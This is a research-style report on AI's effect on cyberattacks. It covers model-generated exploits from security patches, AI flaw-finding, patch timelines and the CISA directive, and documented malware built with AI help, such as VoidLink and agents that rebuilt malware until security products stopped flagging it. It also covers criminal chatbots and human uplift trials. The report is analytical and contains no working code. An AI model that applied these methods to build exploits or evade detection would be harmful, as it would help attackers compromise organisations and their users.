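Attackers often don't need a zero-day, because many organisations install fixes late, and a fix shows where the flaw was. In November 2026 Google found an AI framework built to analyse security fixes and generate exploits from them, as Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*.

Exploiting known flaws used to be slow. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that the WannaCry worm spread 59 days after Microsoft published the fix for the flaw it used. The paper also cites a 2020 analysis by Mandiant in which 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit.

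Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much faster the company's models could exploit flaws. The most capable was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and given only to selected partners. The first test used 18 recent fixes to the part of Firefox that runs websites' code. For each fix, the models received the source code change, a severity rating and working copies of the software from before and after the fix. To show that it understood the flaw, a model had to crash the old copy without crashing the new one. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that could read a secret file the software could not normally access.

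The second test used 21 fixes to the core of Windows. Microsoft doesn't publish its source code, so the models worked from the finished programs, Microsoft's short public notices and a reconstruction of the code made by standard tools. An exploit counted if it gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

The models had three attempts at each flaw and no internet access. Nobody helped them during an attempt, but the researchers had built the test environment and switched off the models' safeguards.

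| Result | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crashed the old copy (of 18 flaws) | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox: working exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows: crashed the machine (of 21 flaws) | 15 | 18 |
| Windows: exploits giving full control | 0 | 8 |

The two models were fairly close in their ability to understand flaws but differed widely in their ability to exploit them. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours, counting only the fastest attempt at each. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model fees, or about $2,000 each.

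None of these exploits alone would get the gang into the bed firm's systems. The researchers tested the Firefox component separately from the full browser, and the Windows flaws help only someone who can already run programs on the machine. A gang that had infected the clerk's laptop could use such a flaw to gain administrator rights, but it would still have to avoid detection, which the tests didn't cover.

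Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator without specialist skills can now turn a month's fixes into exploits in one afternoon for a few thousand dollars. Their results are impressive but don't quite support this. Mythos Preview failed to exploit more than half of the flaws in each test, the Windows exploits cost more than a few thousand dollars, and experts had set everything up.

Attackers also can't easily get Mythos Preview, but they may not need it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that people can download and run themselves. It wrote working exploits for six Firefox releases, using fixes that Mozilla had published in the source code but not yet shipped to users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000.

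Attackers using AI may not even need a published fix to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents found an exploitable flaw well before the public fix, when he knew only roughly what it was about. Open-source projects usually discuss serious flaws privately until a fix is ready, but that protects users less if a rumour is enough to find the flaw. The example is one programmer's experience, so we don't know how often a rumour would be enough.

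### Writing exploits and making them reliable

Two academic tests confirm how much better Mythos Preview was at writing exploits. Anthropic ran its own models on both, and Cheng and colleagues describe the results.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 already-fixed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. A model receives the fix and a vulnerable copy of V8, and software checks how far it gets through 16 steps towards full control of the program. The model has up to 300 turns per attempt. In some attempts the software sent reminders to keep working or finish in time, but no person helped. Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with any of the flaws in the standard set-up, though one succeeded with two when using its own special software.

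ExploitGym is broader, with 898 fixed flaws, but it gives the model more help by supplying a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it. The main test also switched off several defences that real systems have. Within two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

The 157 successes are only 17% of the total, but many of the flaws can't be exploited in this way. The test's creators put the exploitable share at 60–70%, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Counting only those flaws would raise the success rate to about 27%. The test also excludes 69 cases in which Mythos Preview got in without using the intended flaw, though an attacker would count them as successes.

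There is less evidence on how reliably the exploits work. To exclude lucky successes, ExploitBench's software repeats the more advanced steps with the program's memory arranged differently each time. For one older flaw, the published exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's creators, had discussed the plan it used with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. The researchers picked this example for close study, so it doesn't show how often a model can write an exploit this reliable.

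### Finding flaws that nobody knew of

A model's ability to find new flaws is harder to test fairly, because the model may remember old flaws from its training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore had Mythos Preview search for flaws in current software. They gave it a program with its source code and a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, and then separate agents searched different files. Another agent reviewed their reports and filtered out the trivial ones.

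People chose the software and wrote the instructions but rarely intervened in the search. Professional testers checked the reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's makers. In 89% of the 198 reports they had reviewed, the testers gave exactly the same severity rating as the model.

The oldest flaw was 27 years old and allowed an attacker to crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. In another search, the model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed heavily for years. Both flaws now have fixes.

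Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious flaws, but fewer than 1% had been fully fixed by April, so it couldn't publish most of the details. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some of their claims hard to verify.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of three to 13 months. It was less sure about flaw-finding, because companies had found far more flaws with Mythos Preview but had also begun spending much more on looking for them. Anthropic alone had offered up to $100 million in free use.

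Scans of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, also suggest that older tools were already good at finding flaws. Curl's maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier scanners. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find.

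One of Anthropic's own tests combines finding and exploiting flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Researchers took 12 contracts that attackers had exploited in 2026, after the models' training data ended, and gave each model eight attempts without revealing the flaws. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in a simulation and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model, according to Cheng and colleagues. But the researchers knew that every contract had an exploitable flaw, while a real attacker may spend money searching contracts that have none.

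### Mythos Preview's successors and rivals

Mythos 5, released in June 2026, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5. SecurityWeek reported that Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model, was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but far worse at exploiting them. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 lags at exploitation partly because the company chose not to train it directly on offensive tasks.

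OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on expert-level security tasks set by UK AISI. GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks cover a range of security skills, so the similar scores are consistent with Mythos Preview's clear lead at writing exploits.

UK AISI also tracks the length of the longest tasks the best models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

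Models that anyone can download are now only four to seven months behind the most advanced models on security tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Some claims that they have already caught up should be treated with caution. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on the CyberGym test, more than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Axios describes CyberGym as a test of finding known flaws, but the model is given a description of each flaw and only has to trigger a crash. Epoch AI considers the test essentially too easy for leading models. On the harder ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored below both rivals.

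### The race between attackers and patching

If an attacker can turn a fix into an exploit within hours, the bed firm has less time to install it. Even Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of an organisation's devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11, according to Xiao and colleagues.

Researchers disagree on how fast attackers now are, partly because they measure different things. Mandiant measures the average time between a fix and the first exploitation. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this fell from 63 days in 2018 to -1 day in 2024, where a negative number means that attacks began before there was a fix. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the latest estimate at -7 days.

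An average like this can be misleading. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the fix and one flaw 160 days before it. The average is -7 days, even though firms had ten days to apply the fix for nine of the ten flaws.

Most of the drop also came too early for AI to explain it. The average had already fallen below zero by 2024. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 still had a near-zero success rate at developing exploits by itself in Anthropic's internal tests.

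VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. This median covers only exploited flaws, and attackers exploit only about 1% of newly published flaws. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, therefore overstates the finding by writing that attackers exploit half of all flaws within 80 days.

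AI may have contributed to the faster median, but two of VulnCheck's other figures don't fit that explanation well. The share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication fell from 28.93% to 23.43%, though more AI-made zero-days should have raised it. The number exploited within a month of publication stayed at roughly 200, but it should have grown if many attackers were using fixes to build exploits within hours.

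VulnCheck's figures end in June, however, and stronger evidence comes from later in the year. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack that began on 31 August. One operator directed a few hundred agents, running on a cheap downloadable model, at a print-management program. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws published four days earlier and broke into the first victim less than four hours after starting. The campaign eventually reached 395 organisations, about half of them schools. The agents did nearly all the work, far more than a single task, but their speed in writing exploits made an attack possible so soon after the flaws were published.

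Ezra and Zhang write for an investment firm, but their account relies on data from the security company GreyNoise. They also cite Amazon, which saw attackers trying to exploit two flaws in the programming language PHP in October, 12 hours before the fix came out. Details of the flaws had leaked. Amazon's security chief said AI makes it easier to turn a fix or a public notice into an exploit. However, the timing doesn't prove that these attackers used AI.

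### Three days to install a fix

In June 2026, CISA (2026) announced Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tightens US federal agencies' deadlines for fixing flaws and replaces two older sets of rules. CISA gave as one reason that AI "may further narrow the time" between a fix and an attack.

Under the directive, agencies rank a flaw by whether the affected system can be reached from the internet, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. If a flaw is at the most serious level on all four, the agency must fix it within three days, as Smith (2026) explains in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. The agency must also check whether someone has already broken in, according to the security company Tenable. Less dangerous flaws can wait, so the directive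 moves effort to urgent cases instead of speeding up every fix.

Installing a fix within three days would have been enough to avoid the August attack, if one was available when the flaws were published. But the directive's three-day deadline applies only to flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, so the first targets of a new exploit have to act before the directive would require it.

Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to comply with the directive. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires new rules based on the directive by the same date. It is too early to know whether agencies will meet the deadline or whether the directive will prevent break-ins. The directive doesn't bind private companies, and a bed firm with a small IT department may find three days hard to manage.

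### What defenders gain

Software makers can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Epoch AI counted published flaws of high or critical severity at 21 large software organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May. It notes that some of the increase may come from greater interest in looking for flaws. Microsoft fixed a record 206 flaws in its June update and 622 in July, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026).

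Attackers have so far exploited few of the flaws found with AI's help. VulnCheck identified 1,061 such flaws published in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, thinks leading models are currently more likely to help defenders strengthen software than help attackers find flaws first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

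The low rate is encouraging, but it is an early figure. Anthropic's programme for defenders began in April, and Microsoft's and OpenAI's followed in May. Because the median delay is 80 days, many flaws published in May or June that attackers eventually exploit would not have shown up as exploited by the end of June.

The count also doesn't measure how often attackers find flaws with AI. A company that finds a flaw with AI can credit the tool, but a criminal has no reason to. The flaws defenders find with AI may also be more severe than average. Google found that AI-discovered flaws are more likely to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*.

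Finding flaws is now often quicker than dealing with them. Anthropic's programme produced more than 23,000 findings but only 126 published entries, according to Joos. People have to decide which reports are real, then write and test the fixes.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* shows how much work the sorting can take. Over two weeks, UK AISI staff used several models to search a test copy of their research platform for security mistakes. They tried having a model read the source code, letting an agent probe the system by itself, and having a security researcher approve each action a model took.

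Reading the source code was the easiest method to start but took the most human time. The models reported many problems as serious when they were harmless, deliberate or already dealt with elsewhere, and only the most experienced engineers could tell which these were. The other two methods both found a real five-step route by which one user could reach other people's data. One model found it for less than £150, and model fees for the whole project came to under £1,000.

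An attacker has less sorting to do, since one working exploit may be enough. But defenders can search code that attackers can't see, and a fix protects everyone who installs it. The bed firm is protected only once it installs the fix. Until then, each published fix gives the gang another flaw to study, and more fixes are now published each month.

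## What malicious code has been written with AI's help?

Whether the gang gets onto the clerk's laptop through a fake invoice or an unpatched flaw, it needs malware to run there. An AI model can write some or all of that malware beforehand, or the malware can query a model for code, commands or a decision while it runs.

Malware written beforehand with AI's help is far more common than malware with AI features. Guru and colleagues counted 560 banned accounts that had used Claude to develop malware, broadly defined, in one year. Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five malicious programs with AI features that it had detected in 2025. Accounts and programs aren't the same thing, but the first count is about a hundred times the second and covers only one company's models.

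Most malware has little need to contact an AI model while it runs, because it does the same few things on every machine, such as collecting saved passwords and sending them to its owner, and its author can write those parts in advance. Malware that contacts a hosted model needs an internet connection and a working account, which the company running the model can close. The model's answers may also be wrong, and nobody is there to check them.

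Malware written in advance also varies in how much of it a model wrote. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu explains that the security company Bitdefender distinguishes malware that a model writes, often in bulk, from malware that human engineers build faster with a model's help. The documented malware authors range from people who seemingly couldn't program to people who could have written their malware without AI.

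### A ransomware seller who depended on Claude

In August 2025 Anthropic described a seller of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. The seller was based in Britain and had been advertising on criminal forums since at least January. The ransomware cost $400 alone, or $800 with a control panel for managing victims. A separate tool for disguising other programs cost $1,200. The adverts said the products were for education and research only.

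The seller seemed unable to write the encryption or fix complicated faults without Claude. Anthropic inferred this from how the seller used the model, which is reasonable evidence, although a competent programmer might also hand over work they could do themselves. The products began with basic encryption and became more sophisticated as the seller kept asking for improvements.

Anthropic's analysts judged the ransomware capable but name no buyers or victims, so it is unclear whether it earned money or harmed anyone. The case does show that someone with little apparent skill could produce ransomware good enough to advertise.

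The gang attacking the bed firm may have no programmer, but it could buy ransomware from such a seller. It could do so without using AI itself, so no AI company would have a record of the gang. But the gang would gain from the seller's use of AI only if that had made the ransomware cheaper or better than what was already for sale.

### Authors who could already program

The Russian-speaking developer of ScopeCreep, a case that OpenAI published in June 2025, knew much more, including the inner workings of Windows. The developer hid the malware in a fake copy of Crosshair-X, a tool that draws a crosshair on the screen for video games. Once installed, the malware could steal the passwords and login sessions stored in gamers' browsers.

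ChatGPT helped the developer add features to the malware one at a time, set up the servers that controlled it, and debug it. When the malware crashed, the developer pasted the error report and the code into ChatGPT. One request was about a faulty network connection, and another was about a broken feature that was supposed to announce each new victim on Telegram.

OpenAI thinks the malware was probably in use. Some copies appeared on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files to be checked by many security products. But OpenAI saw no sign of wide distribution and didn't consider the malware's abilities particularly novel. It banned the accounts, and the site hosting the fake tool removed it. The developer probably saved time by using AI, but this also let OpenAI see the malware and its servers while the operation was still young.

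An Iranian state group, Temp.Zagros, made a similar mistake with Gemini. It asked for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and its encryption key, and Google Threat Intelligence Group used these to disrupt the group's campaign. Temp.Zagros had previously relied on public tools and was now developing its own malware. Google calls this an advance in the group's capability, but we can't tell how much of it was due to Gemini.

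Anthropic found another Russian-speaking developer in 2025 who knew Windows well but left most of the implementation to Claude. The malware posed as Zoom or as software for trading cryptocurrency. Copies were uploaded to VirusTotal from Russia, Britain and Ukraine within two hours of Claude writing the code. Anthropic reads this as a sign that the developer may already have been using the malware on victims. But malware authors also upload their own work to see whether security products recognise it, so some of the copies may have been tests.

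Anthropic titled this case "No-code malware development campaign", which is strange because the developer understood assembly language, the low-level code closest to what a processor runs. Claude did more to save this developer typing than to supply missing knowledge.

### VoidLink

The most impressive known malware written with AI is VoidLink, a toolkit for keeping hidden control of Linux servers, especially in the cloud. It has more than 30 add-ons for things an intruder might want to do after breaking in. Analysts at the security company Check Point at first thought a coordinated team had built it over several months. Then they found source code and planning documents in a server directory that the developer had left open to the public.

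Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concludes from these files that AI wrote almost all of the toolkit, probably under one person's direction. Check Point says that earlier solid evidence of AI-made malware mostly involved inexperienced people, such as the FunkSec group, or malware that largely copied existing open-source tools.

The developer used TRAE SOLO, a coding assistant made by ByteDance, and first asked it for a plan. The developer supplied an outline and probably a small existing codebase, and the model divided the work among three imaginary teams. It wrote a schedule, coding rules, and tests that each part had to pass. An agent then built the toolkit in stages. Each stage ended with working code that the developer could test, correct or go back to if the agent later broke something.

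The earliest plan dates from 27 November 2025. By 4 December the toolkit worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. Check Point's analysts gave the recovered plans to the ordinary version of TRAE and got code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content. This supports their explanation of how the developer worked, though the plans already contained most of the thinking.

The speed of development is less certain. Check Point Research wrote in *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) that VoidLink would normally have taken three teams 30 weeks but took less than a week. But the 30-week figure comes from a schedule the AI model wrote, and nobody has established that human teams would need that long. Lines of code are a poor measure too, because a model can easily write more than a task requires.

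The developer may also have had a head start. Cisco Talos found VoidLink victims from as early as September 2025, more than two months before the earliest plan. Its analysts think those attacks used version 1.0 and that the leaked documents describe version 2.0. If they are right, the developer spent that week in November rebuilding a toolkit that already worked, which is much easier than inventing one. Cisco Talos refers to a development time of about two months, and thinks even this would be hard for a small team without AI. AI probably saved a lot of time, but not necessarily 29 of the 30 weeks.

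VoidLink's victims were mostly technology companies, with some in finance. Cisco Talos attributes the activity to a group it calls UAT-9921, which may have been active since 2019 and apparently didn't use AI for the break-ins themselves. Talos can't rule out that the break-ins were authorised security exercises. VoidLink records every action and has view-only accounts, which would suit an organisation that answers to lawyers and managers more than an ordinary criminal gang.

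### Filler code and a fake exchange

A model can help attackers without writing the harmful part of a program. Besides the filler code in CANFAIL, Google Threat Intelligence Group found large amounts of AI-written filler in LONGSTREAM, another program that Russia-linked attackers used against Ukrainian organisations. LONGSTREAM's purpose was to download other malware, and its filler included 32 checks of whether the computer was on daylight saving time.

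A model can quickly write pages of plausible filler code that would be tedious for a person to write. AI saved labour here but didn't give the malware any new ability to spy or steal. Google doesn't report how skilled the malware's developers were or how often the filler worked. The filler also helped reveal the malware because it checked daylight saving time 32 times, which few legitimate programs need to do.

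Criminals have also used AI to build phishing websites. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group identified COINBAIT, a kit that imitates a large cryptocurrency exchange to collect login details. Its makers probably used Lovable, a service that turns plain descriptions into working web applications. The site's code contained many wordy status messages, including one that appeared each time a visitor tried a password. Google is confident that a known criminal group, UNC5356, was behind some of the activity, and thinks other groups may be renting the same kit. Google doesn't say how many people entered their details.

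### Malware that AI agents kept rebuilding

Security software detects much malware using signatures, which describe files or pieces of code that analysts have already found to be malicious. Once a vendor issues a signature, all of its customers can block that version of the malware. The attackers then have to change it before they can use it again, which takes time and skilled labour.

The Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used AI workflows to help maintain its hacking tools. These included two families of Windows malware, a kit for breaking into phones, a program that stole passwords from browsers, a phishing platform and a console for managing hijacked accounts. Anthropic says its findings are consistent with public reports connecting the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage operation.

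Agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware. If a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. They then put the new version on servers, ready for use. Other workflows registered web domains, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. People stepped in mainly to improve the written instructions that the agents followed.

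The group's plans and attacks involved more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Many were connected with drones. The group copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out the design, including the parts list, the suppliers and details of an unannounced product.

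The group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used this access to offer malware to guests, as an indirect way to reach some people. It also tried to take over the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It took more than 300,000 national identity records, and registry data on over half a million companies, from a technology authority in North Africa.

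The group got in mainly through device-code phishing, and the North African theft began with stolen login details, so much of what it achieved didn't depend on rebuilt malware. Anthropic doesn't separate the effect of the rebuilding from that of the group's other methods.

The effect on defenders is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose vendors need ten days to notice a new version of some malware and issue a signature, and the attackers need another ten days to rebuild it:

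share of time the malware goes undetected = days until a signature ÷ (days until a signature + days to rebuild)

If vendors take ten days to write a signature and attackers take ten days to rebuild the malware, it goes undetected half the time, and the vendors write one signature every 20 days. If agents can rebuild it in an hour, it goes undetected more than 99% of the time, and the vendors have to write twice as many signatures, one every ten days. A signature would still catch old copies on victims' machines, unless the attackers had already replaced them. GTG-20006 used Claude to replace malware that security products had flagged.

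Anthropic writes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", but in the same passage it says that attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory". The second, more careful wording fits the evidence better, because Anthropic doesn't report how many times the agents rebuilt the malware or how long it took them.

Besides signatures, defenders can use behavioural detection, which looks at what a program does, for example whether it reads every stored password and sends them to an unknown server. McBroom (2026) argues in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* that AI changes how people write malware but not how it runs, so existing behavioural tools still catch it. McBroom works for Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells such tools.

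Her argument may not hold for GTG-20006. Its agents kept working on the malware until a security product stopped detecting it, and if that product also monitored behaviour, they had evaded behavioural detection too. Anthropic doesn't identify the products. It warns against relying on static detection alone, which suggests that it too expects behavioural detection to hold up better.

The rebuilding is a borderline case of AI assistance. It was one task within a larger operation in which people still chose whom to spy on, but no person decided when to rebuild, what to change or whether the result was good enough. VoidLink's developer also left the coding to an agent, but reviewed the work and refined the plans along the way.

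### Malware that contacts a model

The programs that contact a model have received a lot of attention for what they have done so far. Google Threat Intelligence Group's reports from November 2025 to May 2026 describe these five:

| Malware | What it uses a model for | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewriting its own code | Unfinished and unable to compromise a victim |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writing commands that collect documents and system details | A Russian state group used it against Ukraine |
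| QUIETVAULT | Searching a victim's machine for passwords and keys | Attackers used it in real operations |
| HONESTCUE | Writing code that downloads and starts other malware | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Deciding where to tap on a phone's screen | A developed backdoor, but absent from Google Play |

The malware PROMPTFLUX attracted interest because it was designed to get new versions of its own code from Gemini, every hour in one variant. But its developer had disabled the self-updating function in the code that Google Threat Intelligence Group examined, and other features were incomplete. Google then shut down the accounts and other resources behind it.

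HONESTCUE seems to be the work of one person or a small group with limited skill. Google Threat Intelligence Group based this assessment on many slightly different samples that a single VirusTotal user submitted, possibly to test them against antivirus products. Google hasn't connected HONESTCUE to any known attackers.

PROMPTSTEAL, Russian malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025, was the first malware Google saw querying a language model in a live operation. It was disguised as an image generator. While the victim made pictures, it used Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to generate Windows commands for gathering files, then ran them without checking them. A programmer could have written those commands directly into the malware, so it is hard to see what new ability the group gained by having a model generate them each time.

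The Android program PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen, and Gemini replies with where to tap or swipe. Screens differ from phone to phone, so a fixed list of taps would often fail. The security company ESET, which discovered PROMPTSPY, reported that the program used Gemini's replies to stop the phone from closing it. Google Threat Intelligence Group later found that the program's operators could give it other goals.

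Some malware includes AI only for show. Unit 42 examined a password stealer with a built-in connection to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that the AI feature didn't work. Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026), a summary of that research, uses the phrase "AI theater". A second sample did use a model to assess the machine it was running on before installing anything more.

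### Criminal chatbots

Criminals also sell each other chatbots, such as WormGPT and Xanthorox, that supposedly help with anything. These services would matter if they gave criminals a capable model that no AI company could monitor.

Xanthorox's sellers advertised it as a custom-built AI, run on private servers, that would write malware, ransomware and phishing messages. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it combined free, open-source software with several commercial AI products, including Google's own Gemini, and had no custom model. Customers who had paid for privacy were therefore having their requests processed by commercial AI companies. Google closed the accounts and projects it had identified.

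Google's analysts think criminals build their tools on commercial models because they struggle to develop their own. Sellers seem to market these tools like ordinary software. In 2025 they offered free versions with adverts and paid subscriptions with extra features, and promised that nearly every notable tool would help with phishing, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Check Point Research writes that earlier services of this type largely failed to deliver what was promised.

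Some criminals try running downloadable models themselves. In forum discussions that Check Point collected in early 2026, they estimated that a good private set-up would cost between $5,000 and $50,000, and that training would take three to 12 months. They complained that the models produced made-up information. One seller of hacking tools, who presumably had good reason to want a private model, concluded that running one was "more of a burden than something productive".

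That verdict quickly became outdated. Some of the models people mentioned in those discussions were already years old. Later in 2026, downloadable models wrote the browser exploits in Lee's tests and were used to carry out the August attack on print-management software. A criminal with a recent model and enough computing power has less need for either Xanthorox or Gemini.

### Does it matter if the code is mediocre?

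People often say that AI-written malware isn't very good. OpenAI found nothing particularly novel in ScopeCreep, and according to SecurityBrief Asia, Google was still describing AI as an addition to existing methods in September 2026. Unit 42 says this malware lacks novelty because the way to break into a system depends on how that system works. A Windows laptop, for example, has the same weaknesses whether a person or a model wrote the malware.

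Much of the code also never reaches a victim. McBroom collected 405 samples with some connection to AI, and only 12 had turned up on computers that Palo Alto Networks protects. Most of the others were demonstrations, security tests or researchers' uploads. But her definition was broad enough to include malware that merely borrowed an AI product's name, and one company's customers are only some of the possible victims. It is also hard to judge whether 12 is unusually low without knowing how many of 405 ordinary samples turn up on the same computers.

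Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, draws too strong a conclusion from the 12. A success rate is the share of attempted attacks that work, and most of the 405 samples may never have been used in an attempt. McBroom also writes that her company's products blocked every sample sent to a customer, but the company can count only the samples it recognised.

Attackers rarely need excellent code. Baciu describes an attack on a group of British schools by a partner of the 3AM ransomware gang. Apart from the ransomware itself, the attacker relied almost entirely on tools that come with Windows and a few public hacking tools, none of them new. In an earlier Bitdefender study of about 700,000 security incidents, 84% of the serious attacks abused tools already on the victim's machines, such as those that come with Windows.

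Some of the attacker's commands in the schools were also wrong. One command for reaching the backup software didn't match the manual, a typical error for a model working from memory. But when a command failed, another attempt followed within 40 to 101 seconds, no matter how much of the command had to change. Baciu takes this as a sign that a model was reading the errors and rewriting the commands, while a person probably chose the next task. He calls part of this an interpretation, since Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's computer.

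If serious attackers rely mostly on Windows's own tools, as the same evidence suggests, a model that writes new malware saves them work on only a small part of the attack. It should help more in attacks that depend mainly on malware, such as ScopeCreep's theft of gamers' passwords.

Mediocre code may well be enough for the gang. Its program only has to run on one laptop for long enough to copy the clerk's passwords, so it can be badly organised or hard to update. Whether it runs that long depends largely on the bed firm's security software. Poor code will work against a firm with old antivirus software and nobody watching the alerts, but an attacker who wants to stay inside a defence ministry for a year needs better code. Biasini's unskilled attackers, who could do little to maintain what AI had built for them, would struggle more with the ministry than with the firm.

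As with phishing, the known examples of AI-written malware are probably worse than average. Check Point notes that criminal forums mostly show people asking for malware as if using a search engine, while more capable developers leave few traces there. Nothing in the finished VoidLink program indicated that AI had written it, and Check Point's analysts might still think a team wrote it if the developer hadn't left one directory open.

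## Who gains more from AI, the novice or the expert?

The bed firm could face more gangs if AI helps beginners, or more capable ones if it helps experts. Researchers have tried to find out which it mainly does by running human uplift trials. They recruit people, randomly give half of them AI, set everyone the same hacking tasks, and compare how many in each group finish and how fast. Without random assignment, the people who chose to use AI might do better because they were keener or more skilled. To compare novices with experts, the researchers also record each person's skill beforehand and measure the gain from AI at each skill level.

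Testing a model without human participants is cheaper, as Anthropic did when it had its models exploit real flaws. Such a test measures what the model can do in a set-up that specialists built. A beginner using the same model may do worse, because they can ask the wrong question, misread a correct answer or give up. An expert may do better than the model alone, for example by noticing when it is stuck and redirecting it. If a model solves 90% of tasks by itself, it therefore doesn't follow that each user has a 90% chance of success.

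One early trial found that AI gave little help to either novices or experts. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking systems and half technical people without that expertise. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge without AI, then an hour on a similar one with Meta's Llama 3 405B. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and experts 6% fewer, but both differences could easily have been due to chance.

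Meta's design was also flawed because everyone used AI in the second hour. They had just practised, which would make AI look better, but some were short of time because the session ran into their meetings, which would make it look worse. The trial is now mostly of historical interest because the model is several generations old.

### RAND's randomised trial

The trial that UK AISI commissioned from RAND avoided this problem by giving AI to one group and not the other. Aguirre and colleagues ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants were novices and more technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. The trial didn't cover expert hackers, so it can show whether novices gain more than people with some skill, but not whether they gain more than experts.

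Half of the participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Everyone worked on three attack chains, each a series of tasks leading to a complete attack. The tasks involved moving through networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

AI raised the share of novices who finished the easiest chain by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants who did so by 5 points. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most differences in completion were not statistically significant.

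Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either, and they cover only the people who finished. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish slowly, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, while similar people without AI wouldn't have finished and so wouldn't have been counted. The true gain could therefore be larger.

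AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. A gang member who had never attacked anything might learn from a chatbot how to scan the bed firm's servers, but get stuck when he had to exploit one.

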